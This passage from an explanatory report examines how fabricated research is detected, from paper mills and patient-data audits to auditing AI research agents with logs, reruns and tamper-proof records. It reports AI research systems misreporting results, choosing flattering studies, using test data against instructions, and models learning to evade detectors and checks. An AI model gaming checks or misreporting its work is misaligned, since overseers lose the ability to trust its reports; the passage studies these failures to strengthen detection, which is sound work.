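Bowkis and colleagues expect the same effect from training on human approval. How bad the effect is depends on which way of passing the test is easier to learn. A model that calculates its averages from real data will normally pass GRIM, so training on GRIM might teach it to do that. Training on whether a conclusion sounds well supported is riskier, because changing the wording is much easier than doing more research.

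Developers can also do this by accident when they choose between models. If they build ten versions and release the one that sets off the fewest warnings, they favour versions that pass the check, though much less strongly than training would. The safest policy is to keep some checks out of both training and selection. Google cites its accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

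### How paper mills adapted

Paper mills, businesses that sell bogus papers to researchers who need publications, have already adapted to detection several times. Journals use software that looks for copied passages, and an automatic paraphraser such as SpinBot can disguise copying by replacing words with synonyms. But it also replaces technical terms, which leaves odd phrases that a different check can find. Papers appeared with "bosom disease" instead of "breast cancer" and "counterfeit consciousness" instead of "artificial intelligence". The information scientist Guillaume Cabanac and two colleagues described these "tortured phrases" in 2021. Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener now searches for more than 8,000 of them, according to Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases*.

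Text from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, doesn't have tortured phrases. Cabanac could reproduce them with SpinBot but not with language models. "They are much more clever," he says of such tools in *Detection or Deception* (2024), by Gerhard. In the same article, Jennifer Byrne, a cancer researcher who investigates suspicious papers, says the papers she studies are becoming more complex.

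The new tools left traces of their own. In the summer of 2023, Cabanac found published papers that still contained phrases such as "As an AI language model". *How Much Are LLMs Changing the Language of Academic Papers After ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that the word "delve" became 16 times as common in academic papers between 2022 and 2024, and "intricate" eight times as common. Use of both words has since begun to decline. They were weaker evidence than tortured phrases such as "bosom disease", which suggest that someone disguised copied text. "Delve" suggests at most that the writer used a chatbot, as many honest researchers do.

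It isn't clear how much of this was deliberate. Mills may have switched to ChatGPT because it writes better, without thinking about the screener. Either way, a list of tortured phrases is much less useful for new papers than for old ones.

Some paper mills no longer need to invent data. *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop* (Barnett and Spick, 2026) describes mills that run formulaic analyses on large public datasets such as the UK Biobank, trying one combination of variables after another. If someone tests 1,000 pairs of unrelated variables, about 50 will have p-values below 0.05 by chance, and each could become a paper. Barnett and Spick estimate that for some datasets, mass-produced papers outnumber legitimate ones by ten to one.

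These papers use genuine data, so the TV between their data and genuine data is zero, and no test of the data alone can do better than guessing. A checker would have to ask why the authors chose that analysis. Scientists promoted open data partly to make fraud harder, and Barnett and Spick expect other measures to prompt countermeasures too. For example, if journals required researchers to register analyses in advance, a mill could register thousands.

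### Which defences would last

An unpublished test can catch a producer that has adapted only to known ones. A published test can still work, because many fabricators never learn about it or don't prepare for it. The Longest Now's *J. B. S. Haldane on Statistical Fraud* (2012) reproduces a 1941 essay in which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane recalls a misprint in one of his father's papers. The printed sentence said that "unless the blood is very thoroughly faked", repeated measurements will rarely agree. (The intended word was "laked", meaning that the blood cells have broken up.) The misprinted version correctly implies that very close agreement can be a sign of faking, yet nearly sixty years after the essay Fujii was still publishing side-effect rates that were too similar. Published tests may work less well on language models, because descriptions of the tests can end up in the models'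 training text.

A test also becomes less secret as it is used. Sadasivan and colleagues studied watermarks, which are hidden patterns that a developer puts into a model's text so that a program can recognise it later. They queried a watermarked model many times and learned enough of the pattern to help people write text that the detector mistook for the model's. A producer that can see a secret test's verdicts could learn about the test in a similar way. Sadasivan and colleagues also found that an adversary with only five queries to a detector could fool most of the detectors they tried. Repeated attempts help even a producer that learns nothing from them. If each fake independently has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 67%.

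A secret test is a poor basis for an accusation, since the accused can't respond to it. Checkers could use it to choose which papers to investigate, then base any accusation on evidence that everyone can examine. They can also apply tests invented after a paper was published, when the fabricator can no longer change it to pass them.

Running many tests at once gives a fabricator more to get right, but it also produces more false alarms. If 25 independent tests each flag 5% of genuine datasets, 72% of genuine datasets would fail at least one. A checker therefore has to combine the results into one score, which doesn't always help. In the anchoring experiment by Hartgerink and colleagues, the combined score did worse than the best single tests. A combination of tests is itself a test, so adding more can bring a checker closer to the TV bound but can't raise the bound.

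In a random audit, checkers choose finished work by chance and examine it thoroughly, ideally by redoing it. Work that looks convincing is as likely to be chosen as any other. If journals had audited a random 5% of papers, they would have had a 94% chance of auditing at least one of Stapel's 55 fraudulent papers. But 95% of bad papers would go unaudited. This matters less when many copies of one AI model do the work and share its errors.

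Audits also depend on the auditor's skill. Even Schwartz, who knew the subject well, at first missed the wrong formula in Claude's physics paper. If a developer trains the model on auditors' verdicts, the model can learn to make errors that auditors miss, as it can with any other check.

A checker can also collect new genuine data and compare them with the suspicious data, as Simonsohn did when he asked new participants the T-shirt question. This gives the checker information about the genuine process that the fabricator didn't have, because a fabricator can copy the statistics of a public database but not measurements that nobody has made yet. If a hospital reports a study of 300 patients, for example, a checker could take the same measurements from the hospital's next 50 patients and compare the two groups, including relations between variables that no published table contains. The method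 is expensive, and a real change in the patients or equipment could cause a false alarm.

Tests on fresh data and audits that redo the work will probably stay effective longest, because the most reliable way to pass them is to do the work properly. Unpublished tests take much less work and are still worth using if developers don't train on them and producers rarely see the results.

### Training a model against half of the tests

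A small study could begin with the four datasets that passed in the experiment by Taloni and colleagues. Researchers would mix them with genuine records from eye clinics and give the mixture to analysts who had no part in the refinement and could choose their own tests. If the analysts still couldn't tell the fakes from the genuine records, the refinement would have done more than satisfy one set of checks. Four fakes are too few for a firm answer, so the researchers would need a current model to make several hundred more.

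Measuring the effect of training against the tests requires a larger experiment. Developers could give two copies of one model research tasks with known answers and automatically record which experiments each copy actually ran. They would randomly split a few dozen forensic tests into two halves and withhold one half from training. They would train one copy with a penalty for every warning from the other half, and the second copy without any tests. Afterwards they would run all the tests on new work from both copies and use the records and known answers to count the results that were fabricated or wrong.

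If fabrication fell as fast as the warnings did, training on the tests would have made the model more honest, at least in what it reported. But the warnings might fall without any drop in fabrication. In that case, unpublished tests would be worth protecting if the sealed tests still caught most of the fakes. If they caught few, the model would probably have learned to imitate genuine data in general, and keeping tests secret would offer little protection.

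The researchers should run the experiment once with a well-documented process, such as blood pressure during surgery, and once with a new instrument whose readings nobody has published. The TV bound can't be used to predict how much harder the new instrument's readings would be to fake. If the sealed tests caught the invented instrument readings but not the invented blood pressures, checkers should concentrate on measurements that a producer could not have looked up.

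## How much more is caught with raw data, code and logs

Crone's arithmetic tests barely separated fraudulent papers from sound ones, but Crone had only the published papers to work with. The tests may have been weak, or the published numbers may have contained too little information for any test to work. To tell which, researchers can give a checker more than the published paper and count how many more problems the checker finds.

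### Patient records from clinical trials

The anaesthetist John Carlisle, who applied the baseline-table test to Fujii's trials, made a large comparison of this kind as an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers all 526 randomised trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he also had a spreadsheet of the individual patients' measurements.

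Carlisle found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with a spreadsheet (44%), but in only 6 of the other 373 (2%). False data included copied figures, duplicated rows, impossible values and wrong calculations. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if its false data seemed bad enough to justify retraction. This applied to 40 of the trials with a spreadsheet (26%) and 3 of the others (1%).

Carlisle had far more to examine in the spreadsheets than in the reports. A trial report typically gives the mean and standard deviation of about five measurements taken before treatment, or about ten numbers, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle coloured the cells by value, plotted each column in its original order and looked for repeated sequences. One spreadsheet had 536 rows with several copied blocks, which he found only when he sorted the patients by age, height and weight. The journal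 had already published that trial, which Carlisle had edited himself. In another case, the authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

Carlisle's own test of baseline tables would have missed most of these trials. Of 44 zombies, 38 had a p-value above 0.01, the threshold at which the *New England Journal of Medicine* had chosen to investigate. (Elsewhere the paper counts 43 zombies, so even a paper about false data can contain a small inconsistency.)

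The 44% and the 2% aren't directly comparable, because Carlisle at first requested spreadsheets only for trials that already looked suspicious. From early 2019, the journal requested them routinely from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts. Comparing trials from the same country before and after this change is fairer. In Carlisle's table, the number of Chinese trials with false data rose from 4 of 47 to 23 of 49, and the number of South Korean ones from 2 of 61 to 5 of 26. The trials themselves are unlikely to have become that much worse within a year or so, so most of the increase probably came from seeing the spreadsheets.

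A more serious objection is that nobody checked Carlisle's judgements against the truth. Carlisle worked alone, knew who the authors were, and admits trusting them less if they had submitted a zombie before. The false positive rate is unknown because no set of spreadsheets was known to be genuine. Carlisle also missed some problems, and sometimes found them only on a second or third look. The true share of trials with false data could therefore be lower or higher than 44%.

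Later papers have sometimes overstated the result. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* describes the 26% as "entirely fabricated", but Carlisle also counted trials whose authors might have been incompetent. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* reports a separate screening of 374 trials used in medical reviews, which found that 95 (25%) deserved exclusion. That is close to Carlisle's figure, but it is only weak confirmation because the trials and criteria were different.

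Journals are in the best position to ask for patient data before publication, when they can still refuse a paper. Bramley (2024) notes in *Risk of bias and problematic trials* that identifying a problematic trial often depends on these data, which are often unavailable after publication. But a trial refused by one journal can still be published by another, as later happened with 21 of the trials in which Carlisle had found false data.

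### Logs and code from AI research systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) made a similar comparison for AI in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that can take a research project from an idea to a finished paper. They looked for four failures: choosing easy benchmarks, data leakage, choosing flattering measures of success, and trying several methods on the test data but reporting only the best.

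Luo and colleagues ruled out memorised answers by inventing a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule about strings of coloured shapes. In one experiment, they secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test answers, so that even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 nevertheless reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in a fourth. In these runs, it had used part of the supplied data or invented its own dataset, which its papers sometimes didn't mention, but it hadn't looked at the test answers.

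In another experiment, the systems chose which of five studies to report. Luo and colleagues reversed the order of the test scores, so that the study with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen that study before the change, but chose it 49% of the time afterward. A reader who saw only the chosen study could not tell how the system had picked it.

Luo and colleagues then measured how well an AI auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect each failure. They used 100 projects with the failure and 100 without it, and gave the auditor either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

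| Failure | Caught from paper alone | Sound projects flagged | Caught with logs and code | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy or unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Flattering measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Only the best test result reported | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as a coin toss. Logs and code helped a lot, but most of its warnings would still be wrong where failures are uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a failure, the auditor with logs and code would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 sound projects, so about 22% of its warnings would be correct. With the paper alone, about 11% would be correct, compared with 10% if projects were picked at random.

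The experiment was easier than a real audit in two ways. The auditor received detailed rules for the one failure it was looking for. Also, some failures were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues inserted examples by hand. For data leakage, they also changed the logs so that they recorded the flaw accurately. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small model even in 2025, and current models should do better.

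Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested a newer auditor on their own research system, which saves every action in an organised record. They took 50 claims from the system's report, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find the altered ones. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that really were altered) with recall (the share of altered claims that it flagged):

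F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

The auditor scored 0.965 with the records and 0.268 with only the report. An auditor that flagged four of the 25 altered claims and nothing else would score 0.276.

It did less well on two other systems whose records were harder to search. In one, Queen and colleagues had raised a figure in the report from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six audits caught the change. The true value wasn't in the summary file, only in another file it pointed to. In the other, they had deleted a warning that the same data was used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the deletion because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

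Reviewers with little time may get almost nothing out of the code. Queen and colleagues gave eight reviewers one hour to find errors planted in a paper. The four who had only the paper and the code found one planted error between them, while the four who also had the full records and an AI auditor found an average of 3.5 each. The sample is very small, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of the records from that of the auditor. The auditor also helped expose an unplanted failure, in which the research system had downloaded held-out test data despite instructions not to.

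### Running the code again

A checker can also rerun the experiments. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, audited 75 papers by five AI research systems this way. For two of the systems, only 5 of the 12 scores checked matched what the submitted program produced when rerun. One paper reported a score of 25.39 for a program that actually scored 22.79, because the system had taken the better figure from a different version of the program.

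Some of the mismatches had innocent causes, such as missing helper files that made the program crash or random variation between runs. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a process that could resolve such cases. Authors state how to reproduce each figure and table, an AI agent runs the code where it can, and authors must respond to any approved issues before a second check.

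A paper whose score matches can still misdescribe its program. Meng and colleagues designed their own system, ScientistOne, to link every claim to evidence, and it passed all 12 score checks. Yet one of its papers described an "LLM-guided evolutionary search" although the program never called a language model. The method in the paper matched the code in 3 to 14 of 15 papers, depending on which of the five systems wrote them.

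Finding this kind of mismatch is still difficult. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) cites a study in which the best models found 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code. It also cites another in which AI reviewers found nearly all the flaws that researchers had planted in statistical scripts, but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. In both studies the reviewers already had the evidence, so more access would not have helped.

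Human experts also seem to miss problems or disagree. In *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), volunteers reviewed 140 papers by an automated system, with access to the code, logs and raw outputs. They flagged integrity problems in 39 papers (27.9%). Although 95 papers had at least two reviews, only 47 of the 282 reviews contained such a flag, so at most eight papers were flagged by more than one reviewer. Either many reviewers overlooked real problems or many of the flags were false alarms.

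Full records can expose some errors that look coherent in the paper. For example, if an agent tunes its own method but not the older one, a program could count the tuning runs in the log and find 400 for the agent's method and none for the older one. More files would not help with the retailer's advertising data, because the model already had all the observations and the budget rule.

### Comparing references with library databases

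A paper's author can't edit a library database. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues used several of these databases to look for invented references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers, as CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports. For each reference, a program looked up the cited identifier and compared the title on record with the cited title. If they didn't match, the program filtered out likely false alarms and then searched four databases for the cited title. A reference found in none of them counted as fabricated.

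The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. CIDRAP also reports an increase from 4 to 56.9 per 10,000 papers. One in 277 is about 36 per 10,000, so the 56.9 presumably counts fake references rather than the papers containing them. One article on a surgical technique had 18 invented references among the 30 that the team checked.

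This check works even though only about one in 24,000 of the 97.1 million references it covered was fake. A statistical test that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine references would have produced nearly five million false alarms. Topaz and colleagues estimated their program's precision at 91%, which implies that about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged were false alarms, or roughly four for every million checked. A lookup can be this accurate because nearly every genuine reference is in some database, whereas genuine data can look odd for many reasons.

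The audit probably missed many fakes. Practical Neurology notes that the audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers and didn't measure how many fabrications it missed. It would therefore have missed any fabricated reference without an identifier. The audit also couldn't show whether a reference came from a chatbot, a paper mill or something else. A real reference passes the check even if the paper it points to doesn't support the claim.

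Problems can also go uncorrected after they are detected. According to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles at the time.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Machine-checked proof gives a checker the most complete access, because everything it needs is in the proof itself. Someone writes a statement in a formal language, and a person or an AI system supplies a step-by-step proof. A small program called a proof checker then tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

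The method is older than language models. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes two results from 2005. One was a roughly 60,000-line proof of the four-colour theorem, the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The other was CompCert, a program that translates human-written code into computer instructions, with a proof that the translation is correct.

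Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing formal proofs suits language models because "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense". The proof checker rejects the nonsense and the model tries again. Proof checking also partly avoids the problem of models adapting to the checks they face. A model trained to pass GRIM might only learn to invent possible averages, but only valid proofs pass a sound proof checker.

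People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and writes the requirement that "each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and an AI system could prove that it does. The person should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A model trained on proofs could learn to exploit such gaps, and if it also writes the statement, it could choose one that is easy to prove.

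Gaps of this kind seem to be common in ordinary programming. Dong had AI auditors read 110 short programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The first three groups of auditors missed 57 of them completely. Two AI models judged that in 44 of those 57, the written instructions didn't settle what the program should do. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no human made these judgements and one of the models had helped to run the study. A formal version of unclear instructions has to specify what the program should do, and somebody has to check that it does so correctly.

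The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so a person can often read it carefully. But a proof covers only what people can state formally. For example, proving that a program calculates the retailer's regression correctly for every possible dataset wouldn't show that the advertising caused the sales.

### Records that the producer can write

Raw data and logs are much less useful if the producer can invent them too. Dong tested this with 74 small research reports, each linked to a results file and a log of the program that produced the numbers. In 49 of them, Dong introduced an inconsistency, such as a number in the report that differed from the log. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same false number into all three files. An automatic check that traced each number to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent reports and none of the 25 consistent ones.

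An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out from the code what the result should have been. In one case, the code produced 1 but the report listed 1,000. Rerunning the program also exposed such changes, though it missed four faults in which the altered values were very close to zero. A checker can therefore sometimes make up for a false log by recalculating the result. But these programs were tiny, and a checker can't work out by hand what a week of training on hundreds of processors would produce.

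Reading raw data also requires the right method. In another of Dong's experiments, an AI auditor read tables of 120 rows each. Twenty of the tables contained duplicated rows, and the auditor didn't notice the duplication in any of them. A simple program that compares rows could have found it, just as Stapel's colleagues found copied rows in his data.

Carlisle's success with spreadsheets may be hard to repeat for a similar reason. The trials date from 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT, and many of the fabricators had copied blocks of cells. A current model could write a program that generates realistic patient data without copying, and some of the refined datasets by Taloni and colleagues passed a forensic examination. If fabricators adopt such tools, Carlisle's methods would find a smaller share of false trials.

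Records therefore need to come from a source that the producer couldn't have written to or changed. This is fairly easy to arrange for AI agents, because someone else can control the computer they run on and have it log every command and output where the agents can't reach it. If Dong's 25 false reports had come with such a log, it would have contained the true numbers, and the simple tracing check would have caught all 25.

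Some AI research systems already have parts of this. Tang and colleagues separated the program that assigns experiments and keeps the progress record from the agent that carries them out, because an agent that does both can hide its departures from the plan. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) argues that developers should build unforgeable records into what a model can write, instead of asking the model to be rigorous. Dong's auditing system also calculates a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the recorded findings. Someone who doesn't trust the operator can recalculate the digest and compare the two.

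A digest shows only that a record hasn't changed since the digest was calculated, and the record may have been false from the start. An agent could also write a program that prints "accuracy: 95%" without testing anything, and the log would accurately record that output. To catch this, the checker would have to read the code as well.

Securing data from the physical world is harder. Hospital staff can store a spreadsheet on a tamper-proof server and still enter patients who don't exist. The checker then needs evidence from somebody else, such as a laboratory's stored blood samples, which helped confirm the fraud in the stroke-prevention trial. Even in automated research, it is not yet standard to link each claim to the data and program runs behind it, according to *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026).

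### Giving auditors different amounts to see

To find out whether detection is limited more by the tests or by auditors' access to materials, researchers could give auditors different amounts of material from the same projects. They would need several hundred finished projects by AI agents, some sound and some with known errors, including errors the agents made on their own. Each auditor would receive one of four packages at random: the paper alone; the paper and its data; the paper, data, code and logs; or all of these plus the computing power to rerun the experiments. All auditors should have the same amount of time.

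The researchers should compare how many errors the auditors catch with each package at the same false positive rate. Otherwise, a package that only made auditors more suspicious would look useful. With 100 flawed projects per package, an increase from 50% caught to 70% would be about three times the typical variation due to chance, so the study wouldn't have to be very large.

The researchers should also vary who keeps the logs. Half of the agents could edit their own logs, while a separate computer would keep the logs of the others. The researchers would tell some agents in each half to report false results as consistently as they could. If Dong's results hold for larger projects, tracing the numbers would catch these agents only when they couldn't edit the logs.

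A medical journal could run a similar study by requesting patient data for a random half of the trials it receives. The analysts shouldn't know who the authors are or which countries they come from. The journal could also mix in spreadsheets from closely monitored trials, whose patients certainly existed, to measure the false positive rate that Carlisle's study lacks.

If auditors caught more errors each time they were given more material, journals and AI developers would gain more from demanding secure records than from inventing new tests for published numbers. But the gains might stop once auditors had the code and logs, and they might still miss most errors of interpretation. In that case, auditors would be failing to recognise errors in front of them, and only better judgement about the subject would help.
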